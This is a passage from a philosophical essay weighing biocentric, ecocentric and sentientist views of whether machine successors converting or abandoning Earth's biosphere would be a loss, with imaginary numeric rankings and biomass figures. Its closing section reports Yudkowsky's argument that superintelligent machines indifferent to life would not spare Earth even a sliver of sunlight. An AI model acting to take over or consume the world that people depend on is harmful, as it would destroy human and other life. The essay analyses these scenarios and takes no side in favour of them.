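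His *Duties to Endangered Species* argues that if species have objective value, and humans encounter and endanger it, humans ought not to destroy it without an overriding justification. It cites estimates that about a fifth of Earth's species could disappear within a few decades. The conversion would end all species in one decade. More computing hardware is hardly an overriding justification, particularly if the machines could use a lifeless planet instead.

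The argument applies less neatly to the warming, because it is an argument against people destroying species, and the warming has a natural cause. Rolston contrasted natural extinction, which usually makes room for new species, with extinction caused by humans, which ends lineages without replacing them. The warming leaves no room for new species, so he could still call it the loss of every lineage at once. To say that people should prevent it, he would also have to accept a duty to rescue species from natural processes, which is more controversial than a duty to stop killing them off.

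Nearly all species that have ever lived are extinct, though some survive in a sense through descendant species. If a species' value lies partly in what it gives rise to, the whole branching history of life may matter more than any single lineage. Such a history could continue long after the Earth can no longer support it.

### The duty to spread life

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), the chemist Michael Mautner argues that people should spread life through space. He values a pattern common to all cells, in which genes encode proteins and proteins help to copy the genes. The purpose of his *biotic ethics* is to perpetuate this pattern, and the purpose of his *panbiotic ethics* is to extend it to every habitat within reach.

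Mautner concedes that all ethics is subjective but thinks that science can give it a rational foundation. His main argument has three steps.

1. If two phenomena are the same in everything that anyone can observe, they are the same in fact.
2. Organisms behave as if they were pursuing survival and propagation, so survival and propagation are in effect the purpose of life.
3. Humans are living beings and share this purpose, so they should safeguard and propagate life.

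An unconscious machine that copies itself also behaves as if it were pursuing survival and propagation, so by the same reasoning its purpose is to make more machines. The argument doesn't explain why the purpose of moss should prevail over the machine's. The argument's last step is doubtful in any case. Rabbits behave as if their purpose were to produce more rabbits, but that doesn't show that anyone ought to spread them across a continent.

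Mautner also appeals to kinship. He writes that people recognize a cactus as closer to them than a rock, and that all life on Earth descends from a common ancestor. This is a good explanation of why people might care about the survival of moss, but the attachment is a form of partiality, like a preference for one's own family.

Mautner proposes sending capsules of microbes to other solar systems. Solar sails, which use the pressure of light, could carry them to nearby stars or to clouds where new stars are forming. The capsules could also hold hardy plant spores and dormant microscopic animals, which would give evolution a head start. To avoid harming alien life, Mautner would aim at young systems where life is unlikely to have begun. He thinks that proving a system lifeless could take millions of years, and that humanity may not keep the necessary technology for that long. If the microbes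 did meet other organisms, they might merge with them into a new biology, and he says that life would benefit either way. Taylor's followers should find this alarming, because if terrestrial bacteria wiped out the native organisms, the survival of other life would not benefit the organisms that died.

By this standard, the warming is a moral disaster that the makers of the machines could easily have prevented. The conversion is even worse, since Mautner calls self-extinction the ultimate evil. He treats any danger to all life as an infinite risk that no finite benefit can justify. That view is too strong to guide anyone's choices, because every course of action, including staying on Earth, carries some tiny chance of ending all life. If each such chance counts as infinitely bad, nobody can say that one course is safer than another. An infinite risk also fits badly with his own estimate that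 the universe could hold an immense but finite amount of life.

### Who should stay in control

Mautner is one of the few writers on life-centered ethics to address machine successors directly. He writes that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life. To prevent this, he wants control to stay with biological brains that have a vested interest in perpetuating gene and protein life.

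Taken literally, the claim about elimination is too hasty. Replacing human workers with robots doesn't in itself kill other organisms, and wild organisms might thrive if humans disappeared, as Taylor predicted. But Mautner is discussing settlements in space, where other organisms may survive only if someone maintains a habitat for them. Robots that had replaced the human settlers would need neither food nor oxygen, so they would have no reason of their own to keep anything alive.

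This makes sense of the demand for biological control. A ruler who has to eat will keep at least some plants. But biological brains are not very reliable guardians, since humans have driven many species to extinction while depending on others. They have a vested interest only in their own survival, their children and the organisms they need, perhaps just a few crops and the microbes that support them. A machine with a firm instruction to protect every species might do better. The case for biological control is that an instruction can fail or change more easily than a ruler can lose the need to eat.

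Mautner accepts that people in space may need genes from radiation-resistant bacteria, organs for photosynthesis, mechanical limbs and brains that connect to computers. He would even permit new kinds of amino acids and DNA bases, provided that the altered organisms still reproduced through genes and proteins. He would therefore accept a cyborg with photosynthetic organs but not a robot that behaved exactly like a present-day human. A biocentrist who cares whether a being has a good of its own may find this boundary odd.

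### An ecocentric future in space

Andrea Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, reaches a similar practical conclusion from ecocentrism. She most values the Earth's ecosphere and its continuing story, from its past into its possible future. She also sees intrinsic value in individual organisms and their well-being. Because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, she argues that any long-term future for this story must include expansion into space.

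Many environmentalists distrust space programs and would prefer people to repair the damage on Earth. Owe agrees that reducing the dangers humans have created comes first, partly because space expansion requires a civilization that survives them. But she thinks it would be wrong to condemn all future life for what a few generations of one species have done. To her, a thing's value doesn't depend on when or where it exists, so a forest in a distant galaxy would count for as much as a forest in Norway. She writes that the time for simply leaving nature alone is over and that humans should now actively help it, a view that conflicts with Taylor's duty of noninterference.

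Owe distinguishes sustaining life from optimizing it, which means making it the best it can be. Seeding planets with capsules of microbes might sustain life, but it would not satisfy her, because making life start over in a barren place throws away billions of years of adaptation. She would rather build large habitats that contain whole ecosystems, or make a few planets suitable for Earth's organisms and leave billions of others alone.

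Owe rejects a future with only one form of being, whether human, posthuman or AI, and asks how it could be better than a future with trillions of forms. This objection counts against both the conversion and the warming if the machines are all much alike, but it is weaker if they have diversified into millions of kinds. Owe allows that technological design might replace natural evolution, and that future "life" and "ecosystems" could be fundamentally different from today's. Someone who favors machine successors could then describe a varied machine civilization as a continuation of the Earth's story. To resist this, an ecocentrist has to distinguish changes that continue that story from changes that end it.

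Owe also strongly suspects that sentience, or something like it, exists throughout much of the natural world. If it does, her greener universe would be full of experience, and a sentientist might want it too. Her support for spreading ecosystems is therefore not clear evidence that non-sentient life is worth spreading.

### Irreplaceable things

A more conservative reason to protect living things comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. Someone who would swap a fine old building for a slightly finer new one without regret doesn't value the building in the right way.

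*Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren, 2025) begins with a row of poplars by the Thames near Oxford, whose felling the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned more than a century ago. People have since replanted the row twice, and the view is majestic again, but Hopkins might still have said that something was missing. Westeren defends the widespread belief that some things have irreplaceable value and argues that climate policy should prioritize preserving them.

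Cohen also describes some stumps downstream that he grew attached to because he mistook them for the remains of Hopkins's poplars. Their value to him came from years of walks and reflection, and it didn't vanish when he discovered the mistake. Such value depends on a relationship with a person, so it can't explain what is lost after people are gone. A biocentrist also needs to claim that an organism, a species or a biosphere is both valuable in itself and irreplaceable. Cohen's argument is about how people should treat things that have such value, and it doesn't establish that moss has it.

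If living things have value as the particular things they are, it is wrong for the machines to convert the biosphere even if they later grow a richer one from scratch, because the new biosphere would not be the one they destroyed. The case of the warming Sun is harder to judge. No cushion of moss can last a billion years, so a reason to keep a particular cushion stops applying long before then. Only something that outlives its members, such as a species or the biosphere, could still be there to save when the Sun grows hot. A conservative who wants the machines to carry life away from the Earth therefore relies on the value of these larger wholes, as an ecocentrist does.

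Conservatism of this kind gives no reason to create life where there is none. It is a reason to preserve particular valuable things that already exist, and before life exists on a planet, there is none to preserve. Similarly, a man who would never give up his old dog does not thereby have a reason to get a puppy. A conservative might even want to leave a bare planet alone to preserve its untouched landscape. The views therefore differ about a third case, a planet that could support life but has never had any.

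| | Is the conversion wrong? | Is the end of life in the warming a loss? | Is there a reason to bring life to a bare planet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Yes | Only for the last organisms and populations | No |
| Attfield | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rolston | Yes | Yes, because every line ends | Only to continue existing lines |
| Mautner | Yes | Yes | Yes, even with microbes alone |
| Owe | Yes | Yes | Yes, preferably with whole ecosystems |
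| Cohen, if living things have intrinsic value | Yes | Yes, for species or the biosphere | Only to save what already exists |

Stored genomes make it harder to tell saving from creating. Suppose the machines leave Earth with a digital record of every species' DNA but no seeds, and use the record to build living moss long after Earth is sterile. If this moss continues the old species, a conservative has a reason to want the machines to keep the record and use it. If the species ended with its last living cell, the new moss is only a copy, and the reason to make it has to come from a view like Attfield's or Mautner's. A frozen spore avoids this difficulty because it is a dormant organism from the original line. Someone who is unsure whether a copy would count should therefore want the machines to take spores as well as data.

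## Weighing life against experience

If the machines on a ship are conscious and enjoy their lives, the room taken up by moss spores could instead hold the hardware for another happy machine. The choice between them depends on how much value moss has compared with experience, not just on whether it has any.

People who think that living things and good experiences both matter could compare them in at least four ways.

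- Under *equal worth*, every being with moral standing counts the same, whether or not it feels anything. Taylor held this about organisms.
- Under *graded worth*, every organism counts, but beings that feel count for more.
- Under *experience first*, the outcome with better experiences always wins, and life only breaks ties.
- Under *a sum of both*, life and good experience are separate goods, and people add them together at some rate of exchange.

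Owe and colleagues list life and wellbeing separately among the things that might have intrinsic value, so their values could be added together. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) mentions a combination of happiness and biodiversity as one thing a future civilization might try to maximize.

### The five futures in numbers

The figures in this table are imaginary, and each unit could stand for a billion or a trillion beings. The conscious machines have moral standing because they feel, unlike the unconscious machines, which are only tools.

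| Future | Organisms that don't feel | Beings that feel | Good experience minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild world | 990 | 10 | 20 |
| Machine world with plants | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Conscious machine world | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Unconscious machine world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barren world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this comparison, graded worth counts an organism that doesn't feel as one hundredth of a being that does. The sum adds 0.1 for each unit of organisms, on top of the value of any experience. This gives the following rankings, with scores in brackets.

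| Future | Equal worth | Graded worth | Experience first | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild world | 1st (1,000) | 2nd (19.9) | 2nd (20) | 2nd (120) |
| Machine world with plants | 2nd (990) | 3rd (9.9) | 3rd (0, wins the tie-break) | 3rd (99) |
| Conscious machine world | 3rd (50) | 1st (50) | 1st (500) | 1st (500) |
| Unconscious machine world | Last (0) | Last (0) | Last (0) | Last (0) |
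| Barren world | Last (0) | Last (0) | Last (0) | Last (0) |

Adding up worth in this way goes beyond Taylor, so the equal-worth column belongs to an egalitarian who also accepts a premise like Attfield's.

The machine world with plants ranks above the unconscious machine world in every column, and would do so with any numbers that give plants some value and the machines none. The ranking of the wild world against the conscious machine world depends much more on the numbers chosen. Under graded worth, the wild world ranks first once an unfeeling organism counts for more than about a twenty-fifth of a feeling one. Under the sum, it ranks first once a unit of organisms adds more than 0.48.

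Equal worth stops favoring the wild world if there are more than 1,000 units of conscious machines, although it looks like the safest option for protecting the biosphere. Owe and colleagues point out that people can copy digital artifacts onto new hardware, so they could vastly outnumber biological populations and outvote them. If every being has equal worth, those numbers could also give the artifacts more total worth than the biological populations.

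Graded worth avoids treating a person and a bacterium as equals, but microbes are so numerous that the grading has to be extreme. *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) estimates that underground bacteria contain about 19 billion tonnes of carbon, and that a typical one contains about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams. Dividing the first figure by the second gives nearly 10³⁰ bacteria. For eight billion people to outweigh them, each bacterium would have to count for less than about 10⁻²⁰ of a person. A biocentrist can adopt such a weight, but will find it hard to explain why it should be that small and not zero.

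An experience-first view needs no such weight, because no amount of life can outweigh a difference in experience. But life then matters only when outcomes are exactly tied in experience. Such ties hardly ever occur outside thought experiments, so life is almost irrelevant in practice. If taking the spores deprived one conscious machine of a second of mild amusement, the spores would have to stay behind, even if they were the last living things. One could treat very small differences in experience as ties, but a person who repeatedly accepted tiny losses of happiness for a little more moss could eventually have no happiness left.

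Adding the value of life to the value of experience lets life count in ordinary choices without always outweighing experience. The difficulty is deciding how much experience a given amount of life is worth, which first requires a unit for measuring life.

### Measuring life in kilogram-years

Mautner proposes such a unit, the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it exists. A tonne of moss that lasts ten years amounts to 10,000 kilogram-years. In his 2009 paper, he estimated that people could turn the carbon-rich asteroids into 6 × 10²⁰ kg of living matter. He put the total at 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years over the five billion years he expects the Sun to last.

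His comparison with the human population is less accurate. He allows 100,000 kg of living matter to support each person, which gives 6 × 10¹⁵ people, and he describes this as about 100,000 times the Earth's population. About 6.8 billion people were alive when he wrote, so the ratio is closer to 900,000.

A larger discrepancy appears in his later work. *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life* (Mautner, 2014) relies on measurements of the nutrients that organisms can extract from meteorites, of which phosphorus is the scarcest. A kilogram of meteorite yields about 0.0012 grams of usable phosphorus, and a kilogram of dry living matter contains 15.5 grams, so each kilogram of rock supports a little under 0.1 grams of life. The asteroids, at 10²² kg, then support about 10¹⁸ kg of living matter, which gives 10²⁷ kilogram-years over a billion years. That is 3,000 times less than his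 earlier figure, because the mass of living matter is 600 times smaller and the period five times shorter.

He also considers what happens if settlements lose 1 percent of their living matter each year and can't recover it. The total is then the original mass divided by the rate of loss, or 10²⁰ kilogram-years. He puts the total for all life on Earth over the last billion years at 10²⁴ kilogram-years. At that rate of loss, settlements across the whole asteroid belt would add only a ten-thousandth of Earth's total.

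This calculation gives the same total whether settlers build a vast biosphere at once or a small one that lasts much longer. In 2009 Mautner preferred life to last as long as possible, but his unit provides no basis for that preference. He accepts that the measure leaves out the quality of life. It also leaves out variety, so a planet of identical bacteria scores as high as an equal mass of forest, whales and birds.

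### What a biomass count leaves out

The consequences are clearer on the actual Earth. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the carbon in each kingdom of life. Their total is about 550 billion tonnes, including 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and 2 billion in animals. Humans make up 0.06 billion tonnes of the animal total.

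If every animal vanished and the plants, fungi and microbes survived, the biosphere would keep about 99.6 percent of its mass. The estimate for animals could be wrong by a factor of five, but they would still make up at most about 2 percent of the total. This conclusion doesn't depend on one survey, since the figures that Tekwa and colleagues give for each group add up to about 512 billion tonnes, of which animals account for roughly 3 billion.

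Someone who measures the value of life by mass would therefore find the machine world with plants almost as good as the wild world. A sentientist who assumes that plants and microbes feel nothing could accept the same biomass figures but would conclude that everything of value in the wild world had gone.

Most biocentrists probably wouldn't accept a count by mass either. Stems and tree trunks make up about 70 percent of plant biomass and over half of the mass of everything alive. Much of this is wood with little metabolic activity, so a forest would count mainly for its timber. Bar-On and colleagues report research suggesting that plant biomass has fallen by about half since human civilization began. If so, a count by mass implies that people have already destroyed nearly as much value as now remains, and that replacing slow-growing trees with heavier ones would repair the damage.

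Other units give very different results. A typical forest tree in the data of Tekwa and colleagues contains about a tonne of carbon, so by mass it is worth some 5 × 10¹⁹ underground bacteria, but if individuals are counted it is worth the same as a single bacterium. Animals matter far more if species are the unit, since insects alone include about a million described species. Losing all animals would remove less than 1 percent of the value by mass, almost none by number of individuals, and a very large part by number of species.

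A biocentrist could instead try to measure each organism's flourishing, which is closer to what Attfield values. But then she has to say whether a thriving oak flourishes more than a thriving moss or is only larger. Biologists can establish that each is healthy by the standard of its own kind, but they can't supply a common scale for adding the two together.

### Infinite risks and very large numbers

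Mautner's claim that any danger to all life is an infinite risk would avoid the problem of scale, but it can't guide choices. Multiplying an infinite loss by its probability makes a one-in-a-million chance of ending all life come out as bad as a one-in-two chance.

One repair is to drop the multiplication and always choose the plan with the lowest chance of ending all life. This rule ranks the plans, but it would require people to accept a thousand years of misery to lower that chance by one in a trillion trillion. Almost everyone, including most biocentrists, would reject that.

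Another repair is to use a finite number. In 2009 Mautner estimated that the universe could hold 3 × 10⁵⁹ kilogram-years of life. He assumed that each galaxy gradually converts its ordinary matter into living matter and then into energy. A galaxy could then support 3 × 10¹¹ kg of life, about ten billion people, for 10³⁷ years, and he multiplied the result by a hundred billion galaxies. With a finite total, a one-in-a-million danger correctly ranks as better than a one-in-two danger.

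But a large enough finite value has much the same effect as an infinite one. A chance of one in 10³⁰ of losing that future is an expected loss of 3 × 10²⁹ kilogram-years, or about 300,000 times all the life that Mautner attributes to the Earth so far. Someone who accepts this arithmetic should let the present biosphere die if doing so would reduce the danger to the distant future by that tiny amount. To avoid this result, a biocentrist can hold that additional life adds less and less value, so that a second galaxy full of bacteria matters less than the first. This also answers the objection about vats of bacteria, but it means giving up the idea that a kilogram-year is worth the same everywhere.

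### Suffering in the wild

In the imaginary figures, the wild world has slightly more good experience than bad. If its animals' suffering outweighs their enjoyment, the figure should be negative, and the sentientist's judgment of the wild world reverses.

In a 1995 paper proposing a field called welfare biology, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering outweighs enjoyment among animals. His simpler argument starts from the fact, also used by the philosopher Oscar Horta, that most animal species have far more offspring than can survive. Some species produce thousands or tens of thousands of young at a time, and most die of hunger or predation soon after birth. Ng presumed that an animal that dies before it can mate has probably experienced more suffering than enjoyment.

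Ng also offered a mathematical argument from evolution. It has roughly five steps.

1. Enjoyment and suffering motivate animals, but producing them uses biological resources, so natural selection tends to economize on both.
2. An animal that reproduces has an amount of enjoyment *E*, and one that fails has an amount of suffering *S*. For each success there are *n* failures, where *n* is greater than 1.
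3. Because failure is more common, strong suffering is expensive. Selection invests less in it, until the last unit spent on suffering produces *n* times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment.
4. If both kinds of feeling depend on cost in the same way, with diminishing returns, each failure hurts less than each success pleases.
5. The failures are so numerous that total suffering, *nS*, still exceeds total enjoyment, *E*.

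In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, Groff and Ng (2019) found that the last step doesn't follow. Suppose the amount of feeling equals its cost raised to the power of three quarters. The condition in the third step then makes *E* equal to *n*³ times *S*. If there are ten failures for each success, the success brings 1,000 units of enjoyment and each failure brings 1 unit of suffering, so total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering.

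If the power is one quarter instead, one success brings about 2.2 units of enjoyment against the ten units of suffering, so suffering exceeds enjoyment by more than four to one. The totals are equal when the function is a square root. In general, Ng's conclusion follows if the square of the function also shows diminishing returns, and Groff and Ng know of no clear biological evidence on whether it does.

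Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, by analogy with perception. People can tell a 10-centimeter line from an 11-centimeter one, but with a 100-centimeter line they need a difference of about 10 centimeters to notice it as easily. With this function the balance can still go either way, although it leans further toward suffering for animals with more intense experiences. The analogy is loose, since noticing a length is very different from being in pain, and Groff and Ng describe their evidence as suggestive.

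The correction removes an argument for pessimism, but Freitas-Groff (2019) stresses in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* that the new paper does not show that enjoyment predominates. He adds that many writers on wild animals support their pessimism with several sources that all cite Ng's 1995 paper. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore stem from one faulty step.

In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) doubts that models of this kind provide much evidence in either direction. He criticizes the idea that evolution will have made suffering mild wherever an animal can do little to avoid it. There is a good biological reason to share his doubt. A few fish larvae in a brood survive because they feed. If hunger pangs help them feed, their starving siblings probably feel the same pangs, because they develop from much the same genes, and natural selection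 can't easily remove the pangs only from the larvae that will die. Gloor recommends remaining uncertain or studying the lives of representative animals directly.

The disagreement affects how the five futures rank. If the wild world's balance is −20 instead of 20, then under experience first it ranks last, below bare rock, and its loss is a gain. Under equal worth it still ranks first. Under the sum its score falls from 120 to 80, below the machine world with plants at 99. A biocentrist can agree that a starving deer is doing badly and count this against the wild world. But most of its organisms can't suffer because they don't feel anything, so she would still regard its destruction as a grave loss.

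The machine world with plants is a possible compromise, since it contains no suffering and keeps over 99 percent of the wild world's biomass. But many flowering plants need insects to pollinate them, so removing the animals would change the forests too. Anyone who accepts Taylor's duties would also condemn killing the animals to create this world. Groff and Ng mention that some writers think animal suffering justifies destroying habitats. That is a poor basis for an irreversible act when people know so little about whether wild lives are good on balance.

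### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Few people can be certain that sentientism or biocentrism is correct. What should someone do if, for example, she is 95 percent confident in sentientism and 5 percent in biocentrism?

Someone unsure whether sentientism or biocentrism is true can easily choose between a world of unconscious machines and the same world with plants. The world with plants is better if biocentrism is true, and neither is better if sentientism is true. She should therefore keep the plants, even if she thinks biocentrism has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. She doesn't need to know how a tree's flourishing compares with a person's pleasure, because the two worlds don't differ in anything a sentientist values.

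This reasoning fails if the plants might give rise to animals that feel. A sentientist who expects those animals to have good lives has a further reason to keep the plants, while one who expects mostly suffering has a reason to get rid of the plants. The reasoning also fails if the unconscious machines might have moral standing and would have to give something up for the plants. Anyone deciding whether to keep the plants would then have to weigh the chance that biocentrism is true against the chance that those machines matter.

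If the machines are conscious, keeping the plants nearly always means giving something up, since the land, matter or energy that sustains them could sustain more good experience. She then has to compare how much is at stake under each theory. A common proposal is to multiply an outcome's value under each theory by the probability of that theory, add the results, and choose the outcome with the highest total. With this method, even a tiny chance that Mautner is right about infinite risk would override everything else she believes, so she has to exclude infinite values first.

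### The price of the Earth's sunlight

Sparing the biosphere may mean giving up very little good experience. Suppose that conscious machines surround the Sun with collectors and use all its light to produce good experience. To keep the Earth's biosphere alive, they would have to leave a gap for light to reach it.

The Earth's share of sunlight is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit. This is *R*² ÷ (4*d*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. With a radius of 6,400 kilometers and a distance of 150 million kilometers, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

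Let *M* be the value of everything the machines could experience with all the sunlight, and let *L* be the value of keeping the biosphere if biocentrism is true. The gap costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of *M*. With 5 percent confidence in biocentrism, the expected benefit is 0.05 times *L*. Keeping the biosphere is therefore worth it if *L* exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 0.05, or about 9 billionths, of *M*. (If biocentrism gave the machines' experiences no value at all, the cost would arise only under sentientism, but the answer would still round to 9 billionths.)

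This makes a strong case for sparing the Earth, but only on four assumptions.

- The value of the machines' experiences is proportional to the sunlight they collect.
- Sunlight is all that the machines give up.
- The enjoyment and suffering of wild animals cancel out.
- *L* and *M* are on the same scale, although they come from different theories.

The machines may need matter as well as light. The Earth makes up about one part in 450 of the combined mass of the planets. If planetary matter were the limit, sparing the Earth would reduce the machines' potential by over 0.2 percent. To justify this, the biosphere would have to be worth about 4.5 percent of *M*, far more than the 9 billionths required if light were the limit.

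*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, considers using the Sun as material for computers, because it contains most of the mass within four light-years and the theoretical limits on computing depend on mass-energy. If the machines dismantled the Sun, they would have to light the Earth some other way. Over five billion years, a lamp matching the sunlight the Earth now receives would convert about 3 × 10¹⁷ kg into light, less than a trillionth of the Sun's mass. If the machines could do this efficiently, the lamp might take fewer resources than leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. If they couldn't, sparing the Earth might mean leaving the Sun intact, and with it nearly all the nearby matter.

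The assumption about wild animals can also change the result. If their suffering predominates, a sentientist counts the survival of the biosphere as a harm in itself, and at 95 percent confidence this harm could easily exceed half a billionth of *M*. If their enjoyment predominates, she has her own reason to leave the gap.

The common scale is the most doubtful assumption, because neither theory includes one. One way to create a scale is to treat the best outcome for life as equal in value to the best outcome for the machines. In Mautner's unit, another billion years of life on Earth would amount to about 10²⁴ kilogram-years. His 2014 figures imply that asteroids and comets together could provide about 10³¹. The Earth's biosphere would then have about 100 billionths of the maximum value, which is above 9 billionths, so the machines should leave the gap. His 2009 figures lead to the opposite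 decision, because they imply a maximum of about 3 × 10³², which reduces the biosphere's share to roughly 3 billionths.

Someone who distrusts these calculations could give each theory a share of resources in proportion to her confidence in it. Biocentrism would then receive 5 percent, which in sunlight is about a hundred million times what the Earth needs. Baum and Owe similarly propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life, and letting a future civilization optimize the rest of the reachable universe for whatever has the most moral value. They report that Nick Bostrom has proposed setting aside the whole Milky Way and turning nearly everything else into matter arranged for pleasure. Since there are at least a hundred billion galaxies, advocates of optimization might lose very little under either arrangement.

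Baum and Owe consider the case for this compromise strong but not definitive. Biocentrists would concede more than it may seem, because earthly life would never spread beyond the region set aside for it. If that region were only the Solar System, the compromise would end when the Sun did. Followers of Mautner, who want life to spread through the galaxy, would give up nearly everything they hope for.

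These arguments concern what people should want, not what machines would do. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that very powerful machines would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Machines that let this sunlight reach the Earth would have slightly less energy for their other goals, and no reason to accept the loss unless they cared about something on Earth.

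Yudkowsky also doesn't think the Earth could trade for its sunlight. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that a less productive country can still gain by trading with a more productive one, but not that the weaker party's work is worth more than the resources that keep it alive. He points out that people sent horses to glue factories once they had cars, and moss has even less to offer in trade than horses did.

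The argument applies to machines that are indifferent to life. A machine that valued the biosphere at slightly more than half a billionth of its resources would leave the gap without being paid to. Very little concern would therefore be enough, but that doesn't make the concern any more likely to exist, and Yudkowsky doesn't believe that anyone now knows how to build it into a machine.
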